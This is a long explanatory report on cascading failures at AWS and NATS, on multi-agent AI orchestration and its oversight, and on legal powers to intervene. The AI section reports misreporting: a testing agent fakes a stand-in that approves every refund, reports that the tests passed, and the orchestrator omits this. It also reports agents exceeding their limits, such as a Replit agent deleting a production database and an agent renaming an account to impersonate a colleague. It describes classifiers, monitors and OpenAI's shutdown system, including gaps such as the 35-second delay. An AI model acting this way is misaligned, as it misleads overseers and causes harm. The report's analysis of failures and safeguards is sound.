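AWS has since promised a limit based on queue length, which would slow incoming work before queued work starts to expire. It is also building tests of how the manager program recovers. Its existing tests covered operation at large scale, but a program that handles a large fleet well every day may still be unable to take on the whole fleet at once.

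### Health checks that removed working machines

The late network settings also caused an automatic safety check to remove working machines. AWS's Network Load Balancer service regularly tests its own machines and the servers behind them, and takes any that fail out of use. That morning it was bringing new servers into service before their network settings had arrived. Healthy machines alternately failed and passed the tests, so the service repeatedly removed them from DNS and restored them.

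This extra work overloaded the testing system and delayed its results. The delays triggered automatic failover, which moves traffic away from a whole group of data centres. Some customers' applications then had too little capacity left. People who rang companies using AWS's call-centre service heard busy tones, error messages or silence.

Monitoring software detected the problem at 6:52 am. At 9:36 am engineers switched off automatic failover, which brought all the healthy machines back into service and ended the connection errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 pm, after EC2 had recovered. For four and a half hours, AWS had no automatic failover to protect it if a group of data centres really failed. That was a reasonable risk, because failover was already removing healthy machines from service and causing connection errors.

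Removing capacity is dangerous because the remaining machines have to take over the traffic. If machines are busy for a share u of their capacity and the software removes a share r of them, then:

New load on each remaining machine = u / (1 − r)

Suppose an application runs in three groups of data centres, each at 60% of capacity. Removing one group raises the load on the others to 90%, which they can handle. Removing two raises the load on the last one to 180%, so it fails too, even though nothing was wrong with it.

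AWS therefore plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. In the example, a sensible limit would be one group. The software could still respond to an ordinary failure in seconds, but a person would have to approve removing a second group. The drawback is that if two groups really lost power, the software would keep sending requests to dead machines until somebody intervened.

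When ten machines fail a check at once, the failures almost certainly share a cause, which may be a fault in the check itself. Before removing the machines, the software could look for other evidence, such as whether they are still responding to customers.

AWS also switched off the Planner and Enactor worldwide, although only one region had failed. This makes sense because other regions could have had the same defect. AWS said it would correct the timing error and add protections against wrong plans before switching the automation back on.

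### One flight plan and two identical systems

AWS investigated its own outage. After the British failure, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) appointed an independent panel, which could question the operator's explanations. The panel's findings are in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

NATS, the company that controls most air traffic over the UK, receives a flight plan for every aircraft due to cross its airspace. A program picks out the British part of the route and passes it to the system that supplies controllers' screens. At 8:32 am on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The airline had followed all the rules. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had added extra waypoints to the route, as it normally does.

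The program found the point where the aircraft would enter British airspace and searched for the exit. It rejected two candidates, both added by Eurocontrol, because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained that code, but it referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program's result therefore had the aircraft leaving British airspace long before entering it.

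The program treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself to keep bad data away from controllers, as its designers had intended. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds.

The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware. This arrangement protects well against a broken machine but not against a mistake in the program. NATS uses different software in the backups for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. It told the panel that doing the same for flight plans would be expensive to develop and to prove safe. Neither NATS nor its supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, knew of any air traffic organisation that did this.

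A simpler precaution would have been to keep the backup from processing the item that had just stopped the main system. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have done this.

NATS defended the decision to stop all processing. The program could not determine whether one plan was bad or many were, and later messages about a flight may make no sense if an earlier one is missing. The panel still thought the program should have set the bad plan aside. Both might have accepted a program that set aside one plan along with all its later messages, and stopped completely only if several plans failed within a few minutes.

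In June 2024 NATS discovered that the original 2018 software contained a check that would have sent this flight plan to staff while the program carried on with the others. Frequentis Comsoft rewrote much of the software in 2021, and the new version lacked the check. NATS had not known about the check, so it had no reason to notice its absence.

### Four hours to reach the right expert

Staff could still type in flight plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, while the program handled about 800 in a busy hour. The control centre at Swanwick had only seven terminals for this, because people normally used them just to correct the few plans that the program rejected. Controllers' systems held about four hours of flight data in advance, which gave the engineers some time.

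| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:32 am | Both copies of the program stop |
| 8:59 am | The engineer on duty tries restarting the software |
| 9:06 am | First contact with the on-call specialist, who is at home |
| 11:00 am | Flight restrictions begin |
| 11:47 am | The specialist arrives |
| 11:53 am | NATS contacts one of its design experts |
| 12:32 pm | The stored flight data runs out |
| 12:39 pm | NATS holds its first call with Frequentis Comsoft |
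| 2:27 pm | Automatic processing resumes |
| 6:03 pm | The last flight restrictions end |

Restarting the program did not help. The message system that fed it removed a plan from the queue only when the program confirmed that it had finished with it. The program never finished with the plan for the Paris flight, so the plan stayed at the front of the queue and stopped the program again at every reconnection. NATS's engineers knew both systems well, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, better understood how they worked together. It estimated that it found the solution within 30 minutes of being asked.

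The engineers had followed the normal procedure of exhausting one level of expertise before calling on the next. The specialist was at home because NATS matched its engineering rota to planned maintenance and had planned none for the holiday, though airlines called it one of their busiest days of the year. A full restart required somebody on site, and the journey took an hour and a half. Nobody had overall charge of the incident, so no single person was responsible for deciding to skip a level.

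Automatic processing resumed 1 hour and 48 minutes after the first call with the supplier. At that pace, a call at 9:30 am would have restored it by about 11:20 am, with more than an hour of stored data left. There would still have been delays, but probably far fewer. A rule to phone the supplier as soon as both copies stop would have the minor drawback of occasionally wasting an engineer's morning.

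The stored data could not replace the program for long, because aircraft change speed, height and route. NATS first limited traffic across British airspace to 360 flights an hour, then to 60, and then, at 1 pm, to 30. Airlines and airports got little warning. The first conference call with them began more than three hours after the failure, and some smaller airports learned of the failure from the news.

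The panel found no reported safety incidents directly caused by the failure. The CAA estimated that it affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 had delays of over three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. Some passengers did not get home until the end of the week because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

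### What has changed since 2023

NATS quickly installed filters to keep a similar plan from stopping the program again. The CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review* (2025) lists other changes, including a new command structure for incidents and a policy of warning airlines earlier. In February 2025 the industry held its first joint exercise for a major failure, and plans to repeat it every year. The CAA also credits NATS's response to an incident in July 2025 with avoiding disruption on the scale of 2023.

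By June 2026 the CAA had marked all 34 of the panel's recommendations as complete or built into continuing work, according to its *Addendum* (2026). Some of these labels are generous. For example, the panel had recommended new laws that the government had not yet passed, and the CAA counted these as part of "long term legislative planning". The panel had asked NATS only to review its policy on using different software in backups, so completing that recommendation does not mean the flight plan backup now runs a different program.

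Another NATS system, the National Airspace System, failed on 8 September 2026. It holds flight data for the control centres. According to Airways' *NATS Traces September 8 UK Air Traffic Failure to Millisecond Software Defect*, the failure began when a member of staff made a valid request for one of the codes that identify aircraft on radar. The program paused the request to handle a more urgent message, as it often does. But this message had arrived during the thousandth of a second when the program was halfway through updating a value. An old defect kept the request from resuming properly, which corrupted other flight data.

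Like the AWS fault, this one depended on timing. Such defects are hard to find by testing because a test would have to interrupt the program at exactly the wrong moment, and the program may run for years before that happens by chance.

Controllers at the London centre lost some live flight data and switched to a manual procedure they had practised, according to NATS (2026). They themselves agreed each aircraft's handover with neighbouring centres. This took more effort, so NATS reduced the number of flights. It handled 6,094 that day, about three-quarters of the 8,000 it had expected, and more than 2,000 were delayed, cancelled or diverted. The restrictions lasted about six hours, according to EconoTimes' *Guardian Reports NATS Chief Joked About Unpopularity as CAA Reviews September Outage* (2026).

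Airlines UK's *UK airlines comment & letter to Transport Secretary* (2026) called the 2026 failure the third major NATS failure in three years and complained that airlines had to pay for other organisations' mistakes. The CAA is reviewing the failure and how NATS carried out the earlier recommendations, with a final report due by 8 March 2027.

The programs that failed in 2023 and 2026 are both old, and NATS plans to replace them. When the independent panel reported in 2024, the replacement was due in 2030, having been planned first for the 2000s and then for 2015. The panel also warned that the staff who know the old systems will have retired by then. Such a long delay makes fallbacks more important, because each year fewer people can repair the system quickly.

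### What the fallbacks depended on

A fallback has to work without the system that has failed. In September 2026, British controllers could still see aircraft on radar and talk to pilots throughout, so losing some flight data slowed traffic but endangered no one. During the AWS outage, customers with copies of their databases in other regions could keep using those copies, although copies in different regions fell out of sync.

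Other parts of AWS were less independent than they looked. Its customer support site moved to another region as planned, but a component that handled account information began returning invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers. The designers had provided a way to bypass the component if it failed to respond, but not if it gave wrong answers. Australia's dispatch software had the same weakness when it accepted false forecasts of zero. In every region, some customers of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, could not run queries because the login check used a service in Northern Virginia. An operator could find such dependencies by cutting off one region during a drill.

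Practice probably helped in London in 2026, since controllers already knew how to hand over aircraft manually. How much it helped is hard to say, because the fault affected only part of one centre's data, whereas the 2023 failure stopped automatic flight-plan processing for the whole country. AWS's engineers had to work out in the middle of the night how to recover from congestive collapse. They did it well, but a rehearsed procedure might have saved most of the two hours before they found the right method.

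Even a well-practised fallback may have too little capacity. In 2023, an hour's worth of flight plans would have taken more than 13 hours to type in. NATS told the panel that matching 80% of the program's capacity would take about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, and that so much typing would introduce dangerous errors. On cost alone, the extra staff would be worthwhile only if they prevented a failure on the scale of 2023 every seven to nine years. The panel agreed that hiring them was not justified, though it asked NATS to look for smaller improvements. For a system this large, it is probably better to spend the money on repairing the program faster and accept a limited service until it is fixed.

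The order of the restart also matters. At NATS, engineers had to take the Paris flight plan out of the queue before reconnecting anything. At AWS, new servers needed a lease and then network settings before they could safely take traffic, but the load balancers started using them too early. Staff were more careful with Lambda, which runs small programs on demand. While capacity was short, they held back background jobs so that requests from waiting users could go first, then worked through the backlog.

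When the login credentials on Redshift's machines expired, its automation tried to replace the machines, but EC2 could not supply new ones, so some databases became unavailable while they waited. Engineers stopped the backlog of replacements from growing at 6:45 am on 20 October, and the last affected databases returned at 4:05 am the next day. Pausing automatic replacement as soon as EC2 stopped launching machines might have kept more databases available.

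## AI models that direct other agents

The programs that failed at AWS and NATS exchanged records in fixed formats, but an orchestrator model, a language model that directs other AI agents, gives instructions in ordinary prose. An agent can follow such an instruction sensibly and still do the wrong job.

By 2026 programmers could use orchestrator models in everyday tools. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes how a lead agent in Anthropic's coding tool can assign research, debugging and building to other agents that work in parallel. Each agent runs in a loop in which the model plans a step, ordinary software called the harness carries it out, and the result goes back to the model.

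### One software task

Suppose an online shop wants a button that lets customers claim refunds. Its brief requires a manager to approve any refund above £100 and bars agents from touching the live customer database. The orchestrator divides the job into payment code, a web page and tests, and assigns each part to a different agent. It writes each agent's instructions and sets its permissions. The payment agent, for example, can edit the payment code but not publish it. When the agents report back, the orchestrator accepts each part, returns it or creates a new task. It then tells the shop when the button is ready.

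The first error could be in how the orchestrator divided the work. The shop's monthly accounts count every payment as income, so somebody has to subtract refunds there too, but the orchestrator didn't assign that job to anyone. The accounts will be wrong even if all three agents do their parts perfectly.

The orchestrator could also lose a constraint when it writes the instructions. If it asks the payment agent for "a function that refunds an order" and leaves out the £100 limit, the agent cannot apply that limit. Long briefs make this likely. If each handoff drops any given constraint 2% of the time, a brief with 20 constraints arrives complete 67% of the time after one handoff and 30% of the time after three. Attaching the original brief to every instruction would prevent this, but each agent would have to read a lot of text about other agents' work.

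An orchestrator could accept a false report from an agent it directs. Suppose a shop's manager asks an orchestrator to add a refund button. The testing agent can't connect to the payment system, so it writes a stand-in that approves every refund, then reports that all tests passed. In its summary, the orchestrator tells the manager that the button was tested but doesn't mention the stand-in.

The rule about the database is easier to enforce than the £100 limit. Without a password for the live database, an agent can't change it, whatever its instructions say. A written ban is weaker, because an agent can break it. Li and colleagues mention a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database during a code freeze, when it had no authority to change anything. No permission setting can enforce the £100 limit while the agents work, because the limit applies to what the finished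 code will do.

### Where errors enter

Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues produced the best-known classification of multi-agent failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They studied complete records, or traces, of about 150 runs and sorted the failures into 14 types. People who applied the list independently agreed closely with one another. A language model then labelled 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems. About 44% of the failures concerned the system's design, including agents that repeated steps or disobeyed the task description. Another 32% arose in the interaction between agents, and 24% came from stopping too early or checking the result badly.

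"Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" tested a remedy in ChatDev, a simulated software company made up of agents. Work could go back for revision until a supervising agent confirmed that the reviewers were satisfied. Success on a small set of programming tasks rose from 25% to about 41%. The paper's failure rates are out of date because its models belonged to the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, along with some open ones. The types of failure may last longer, since a better model can still receive an incomplete instruction.

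A label such as "incorrect verification" describes how a run failed but does little to help prevent the next failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, therefore traced 95 failed runs back to the earliest error that led to the failure. In the 44 runs with incorrect verification, the original error was a wrong decision in 16, an invented fact or result in another 16, and a corrupted handoff in 6. The rest began with misread observations or defective briefs. A checker would have had to look at something different for each type of error.

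In the larger of the two collections studied, the typical run went wrong 18% of the way through, but the failure became visible much later. In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence of the error before the run ended, but agents acted on it in only 7. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the orchestrator detected a loop and made a new plan that still relied on the wrong fact that had caused it, so the loop came back in another form.

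Wang and colleagues then considered which checks could have reached each error.

| Check | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the agents did not use | 74% |
| A task description and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking facts against the outside world before acting | 43% |
| A rule that stops a stalled run | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
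| Human review | 33% |
| Tests of the output | 21% |

These percentages are judgements about old traces, because nobody reran the agents with the checks in place. Claude, a language model, made them by following a written protocol, and it had information that every run had failed. A judge working on live runs would not have that information. It would also find apparent contradictions in runs that were going well, and could raise as many false alarms as Australia's price triggers. The study included no successful runs, so it could not measure how often this would happen.

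The traces come from collections published in 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often the newest models fail. However, Wang and colleagues cite some independent evidence that errors start early. In another 2026 study, of 1,794 coding-agent runs, the first error also usually came long before its symptoms.

### Does a central coordinator help?

An orchestrator gives people one place to record instructions, limit permissions and stop the work. Models also seem to work well under an orchestrator. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with well-defined requests and results, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

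In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues tested 180 combinations of model, task and team structure, using OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models available in 2025. When agents worked independently and software only combined their answers, errors grew to 17.2 times the level for a single agent. With a central coordinator, they grew to 4.4 times that level. Neither figure can be a multiple of the share of tasks failed, because an agent that fails 40% of its tasks could fail at most 2.5 times as many. But the comparison suggests that a coordinator catches many errors that would otherwise reach the final result.

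The benefit of using a team of agents depended heavily on the task. Central coordination improved results by about 81% on financial analysis, which agents can divide into parallel parts. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Coordination also added less when the single agent was already good. Newer models may therefore need teams for fewer jobs, although they can also manage much larger teams when a job divides well.

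The case against a central coordinator is that its errors reach every agent it directs. In one of the systems that Wang and colleagues studied, about a fifth of the failed runs went wrong at the start because the coordinator gave its agents a garbled version of the task or a different task.

A coordinator's own mistakes can offset the benefit of having it check other agents' work. In an invented example, ten agents each get their part of a job wrong 10% of the time, so a job has one wrong part on average. A coordinator that catches 70% of these errors cuts the average to 0.3. If the coordinator also misunderstands one job in twenty and spoils all ten parts, the average rises to about 0.8. The team still makes fewer errors on average than it would without the coordinator, but most of the remaining errors are in jobs where all ten parts are wrong, and these results can look very convincing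 because the agents agree with one another.

Summaries make such errors harder to find. A manager who reads only the orchestrator's account of the refund button learns only what that account includes. The remedy is to let an independent checker see the brief, the code and the test results directly. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a checker with only the worker's information adds little.

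A coordinator also has no control over agents run by other organisations. Reid and colleagues point out that a company can govern all its own agents but not the other companies' agents they deal with. A2A, a protocol for such dealings, lets an agent advertise what it can do without revealing its plans, tools or prompts. In *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that this protects each company's methods but makes it harder to find faults, check work and assign liability. If the refund agent hands a payment to a bank's agent, the shop can record its own request and the bank's answer, but not what the bank's agent did in between.

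### What human reviewers miss

A person could in principle check everything the orchestrator accepts. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this with a single coding agent. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a defect that the checks missed in the other two. All participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

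Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers whether they are sure is therefore a poor way to find work that needs another review.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but frequent use of AI agents made no difference. This fits Bainbridge's argument that overseers need practice at the work they oversee. The groups were small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

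Time spent on a task was a better sign than confidence that a participant had dealt with the defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with it and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the difference must be the time it took to make the repair. A recent failure may also have made people more alert. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects immediately after a task with a visible error, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this holds up in a larger study, a company could plant occasional errors in the work it sends to reviewers to keep them alert.

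Laboratory volunteers may take less care than engineers who will have to maintain the code, but each participant had only one short function to review, with the requirements one click away. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers also took shortcuts, trusting an agent's plan to show what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Careful review of a large team is out of reach for one person. At 10.8 minutes for each of 1,000 agents, a single round would take 180 hours. Li and colleagues offer a way to decide how far apart checks can be:

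Steps between checks = ln(target) / ln(chance that each step is right), rounded down

If each step is right 95% of the time, a task can run for at most 13 steps between checks and still have at least an even chance that the stretch contains no error. A 100-step task then needs eight checks. If each check repairs errors 99% of the time, the chance that at least one check leaves an error behind is at most 3.8%.

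Under the same assumptions, a single check at the end would leave an error only about 1% of the time, even without the other seven checks, but only if a reviewer could repair 100 steps of accumulated errors as reliably as 13. The assumed repair rate of 99% is also far above what people achieved in the experiment. With a rate of 39%, the limit rises from 3.8% to 94%. The better reasons for checking along the way are that some actions can't be undone and that errors tend to enter early, when they are still easy to fix.

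### A team of 1,000 agents

Anthropic avoided much of the reviewing problem by choosing a task that a computer can check. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The first version, in September, had taken a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days. The second team had a head start because Anthropic gave it 47 results proved in the first project and a list of 60 statements to prove.

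The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so a helper could not pass off an unfinished proof as complete. The refund button has no such check. Tests can show that a £150 refund waits for a manager's approval, but only if somebody thought to test for that.

Each agent worked on its own virtual machine without internet access. Its only outside connection was a gateway that passed requests to the model, the shared files and a database. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, checked every command and file edit before it ran. A second monitor reviewed the team's actions separately.

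The shared database mattered as much as the lead agent. Helpers used it to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work. In early attempts at the September proof, agents had lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. A record that every agent can read also lets people check the work without relying only on the lead's summaries.

When Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on one machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Separate machines solved this, but all 1,000 agents still depended on the same gateway and database.

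Martin calls the project a toy experiment, but it is good evidence that agents can do difficult work under tight limits. Testing whether the same limits would catch a harmful command would require agents that attempt one.

### Stopping every agent

The shutdown signal that Reid and colleagues recommend works only if every agent in the chain passes it on. OpenAI's system for its research computers, announced in November 2026, operates at a point that all the agents share.

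OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks jobs that use OpenAI's models and can stop them. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), monitoring models examine what the agents do and either raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID number to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks this number and refuses the request.

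An agent can't plan another step without its model, so this should stop every helper that belongs to the job, even one that its orchestrator has lost track of. It would not stop an ordinary program that an agent had already started, or a helper running on another company's model. The shop in the example would need a separate way to block payments.

OpenAI states that model output halts within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. 凤凰网 reports that the delay arises because the system stores permissions for a short time instead of checking them each time, and that the company is working to shorten the delay. An agent that acts every five seconds could take seven more steps before it stops, and a team of 1,000 such agents could take 7,000. If a person has to read an alert first, the delay before the decision could easily be longer than the 35 seconds after it. *Après les dérapages de ses IA,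 OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) mentions an earlier alert that did not lead to the expected stop, a failure that stopping the model faster would not have fixed by itself.

If Control Room fails, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. This is sensible for research, where an idle job rarely hurts anyone, but agents that run a warehouse or a hospital's bookings would need a fallback.

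Wang and colleagues warn that an agent restarted from an earlier state may repeat actions it has already completed, including payments. Conventional software guards against this by giving each request a key and ignoring any later request with the same key. But a language model writes its request again after a restart, and the new version may not match the old key. Before restarting the refund agents, the shop should check with the bank which refunds have already gone out.

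### Limits and records

The evidence for the proposed controls is uneven.

| Measure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Revision until a supervising agent accepts the reviews | Tested in ChatDev, with older models |
| Separate machines, a gateway and a check on every command | Used in Anthropic's team of 1,000 |
| Central refusal of model output | In use at OpenAI, which supplied the 35-second figure |
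| An independent judge of unused evidence | Assessed on past failures, without a live trial |
| A shutdown signal to all sub-agents, with time limits | Recommended by Reid and colleagues |
| Fuller records of work between companies' agents | Called for by Xiong and colleagues |

Time limits are easy to add and deal with a common failure. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited for a reply for its remaining 81 turns. A rule that stopped any agent after ten turns without new information would have saved most of this time. The rule would not have restored the account's name, so a stopped agent should also leave a list of what it changed.

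A cap on the number of agents has to apply to the whole team. If the limit is instead three helpers per agent, and each helper can start three more, the team can reach 364 agents with five levels below the orchestrator. The gateway is a natural place to enforce a cap because it can count every agent that requests model output. Anthropic fixed its team at 1,000 agents from the start, which also makes it easier to tell whether a stop has reached all of them.

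A useful record of a handoff would contain the original brief, the instruction and permissions the agent received, its report, and the evidence the orchestrator relied on to accept that report. With this record, the shop could find the missing £100 limit by comparing the brief with the instruction. The record also has to cover the harness. Wang and colleagues found that a content filter had cut off the orchestrator in 26 of 58 runs in one public collection. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In the collection, 21 of those failures were labelled as the fault of an agent other than the orchestrator, most often the one that browsed the web.

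## Legal duties and public powers to intervene

OpenAI decided for itself how quickly its research agents must stop. Companies that run electricity grids, stock exchanges and robotaxi fleets have less freedom, because public rules partly determine who must monitor the system and who may order a stop. Some of these rules apply to the participants and others to the orchestration layer. Many cover both conventional software and AI.

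### A duty to keep the grid running

After the blackout of 2003, the US Congress made reliability standards for the grid mandatory. NERC writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC's *Order No. 817* (2015) approved more precise duties for the organisations that operate the grid.

Most of these duties fall on whoever runs the orchestration layer. NERC's *Transmission Operations* requires each transmission operator to act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by instructing others. NERC's *Reliability Coordination* standard on responsibilities places a similar duty on reliability coordinators, which oversee wider regions. A power station that receives such an instruction must comply unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate a safety, equipment or legal requirement.

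American control room operators who see an overload coming have a duty to act, even if the remedy departs from the merit order. In 2025, Spain's operators may not have been sure they could do the same.

Other NERC standards cover the tools that staff rely on. Operators must assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes and have a separate monitor that warns the control room when the alarm software fails. FirstEnergy's operators had no such warning in 2003. An older version of NERC's *Reliability Coordination* standard on monitoring and analysis gives control-room staff the authority to approve planned outages of their monitoring tools, so a technician who wants to update the state estimator during a heatwave needs their permission. If a test of the backup data links fails, repairs must start within two hours.

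The standards don't prescribe how a dispatch program should reach its answer, so they would apply unchanged if an operator switched to a machine-learned program. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. But assessments every 30 minutes are too infrequent to help in a collapse as fast as Spain's, so automatic protection is still necessary.

### Separate rules for traders and exchanges

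US securities law regulates the participants and the orchestration layer under different rules. The Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, covers brokers that send orders to an exchange. Their software must check each order before sending it and block any that exceeds a credit or capital limit or looks like a mistake. Each broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

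A failure at the trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012 shows why the checks have to be automatic. Faulty conventional software sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but nothing blocked further orders once the account exceeded that limit. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, the first penalty under the rule.

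Regulation SCI, which dates from 2014, requires exchanges to test their systems, maintain enough capacity, and have backups that can resume trading by the next business day. For certain critical systems, the target is two hours. Exchanges must notify the SEC immediately of a serious fault, and selected members must take part in a test of the backups at least once a year.

The SEC can suspend trading in a stock for up to ten business days and, unless the president objects, close an exchange for up to 90 days. These powers suit emergencies that develop slowly. In a fast one, brokers' checks limit each firm's orders, and exchanges' automatic halts respond to the combined effect of everyone's trading.

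### What the EU AI Act requires now

The EU's AI Act instead sets one group of duties for high-risk AI in many industries. Most of those duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The table draws on the text of the amendments and on the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

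| Duties | Apply from | In effect on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Yes |
| Transparency, such as telling people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk AI in listed uses, including electricity supply and road traffic | 2 December 2027 | No |
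| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | No |

Article 14, on human oversight, is among the postponed duties. It will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, override their output and stop them safely. A separate article will require the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Lawmakers postponed both duties by 16 months for electricity and road traffic.

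Their practical reason was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines, in April and August 2025, for working out the technical details. By October 2026 those bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Without the rest, companies would have had to decide for themselves what effective oversight means.

The delay could last much longer for some systems. AI already in use on 2 December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. A private grid company could install a system in November 2027 and run it for years outside the high-risk rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

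### Which software counts as a safety component

In electricity and road traffic, the high-risk rules cover only AI that serves as a "safety component". McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that a government must also have designated the company using it as critical. The rules would not cover the same program at an undesignated company.

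The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limit the term to AI that directly protects the physical infrastructure. The Commission's examples, also listed on its page *Critical Infrastructure*, are hard to reconcile with the accidents described earlier.

An AI system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, and so is a translation tool that helps a control centre talk to drivers. AI that forecasts grid imbalances is not, because the Commission sees no direct link between the forecast and the harm, although it acknowledges that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability. In Australia in August 2025, however, false forecasts went straight into the dispatch program and disturbed the grid's frequency within minutes.

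The Commission also classifies AI that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as grid stability. It is not high-risk if it flags anomalies for a human operator to check, though in most control rooms this would be the same task as supporting those decisions.

The amended law may cover more than the Commission's examples suggest. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official publication of the amendments, excludes AI intended solely for purposes such as optimisation, efficiency or automation, which describes many orchestration layers. But the amended Article 6 still covers a system if its failure would endanger health and safety. A grid operator could conclude from the recital that its forecasting tool is exempt, while a regulator could cite the article to conclude the opposite. The Commission drafted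 its examples before the amendments took effect, so the final guidelines could resolve this.

Under the draft, companies should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. This is sensible if the backup is independent. The backup for British flight plans was not independent, so a regulator should ask what a backup shares with the main system before accepting it as a reason to exempt that system.

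Conventional dispatch software may be outside the Act. The Act's definition of AI covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and Commission guidance excludes some long-established optimisation methods. Yet the 2026 amendments list AI "based on search and optimisation" among the types that official assessors may be qualified to examine. Robotaxis mostly come under vehicle-approval law rather than the Act.

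Once the high-risk duties apply, national authorities will supervise AI in critical infrastructure and can order a company to correct or withdraw a system. The EU's AI Office supervises AI built into very large online platforms. If a national authority asks it to investigate one of these systems, the office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers, so this process can help correct a bad design but is too slow to stop a failure in progress.

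### Emergency orders to robotaxis

California has given officials a much faster power over robotaxis through a 2024 law, AB 1777, and rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a local emergency official can send companies an emergency geofencing order, an electronic message that marks an area as closed. Within two minutes of receiving the order, each company must direct its fleet to leave the area, and no more of its cars may enter. A company that disobeys can have its permit restricted or suspended.

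Companies must also answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the car's situation. This duty began on 1 July 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The geofencing duty probably began on the same date, since both come from the same law, but the DMV's announcement gives no date for it. No confirmed use of an order seems to have become public by early December.

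During San Francisco's 2025 power cut, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Officials could have issued an order without relying on the mayor's call to the chief executive or waiting on the company's hotline. The order would have helped most early in the evening, by keeping more cars from entering the dark streets.

The two-minute limit appears to cover only the time the company takes to send the instruction, so the cars may take longer to leave. Suppose 40 robotaxis in a closed area meet a blocked street and ask for help. If ten helpers take a minute over each request, the last car waits four minutes before it can continue. An order is useless if the company has lost contact with its fleet, as press reports suggest happened in Wuhan.

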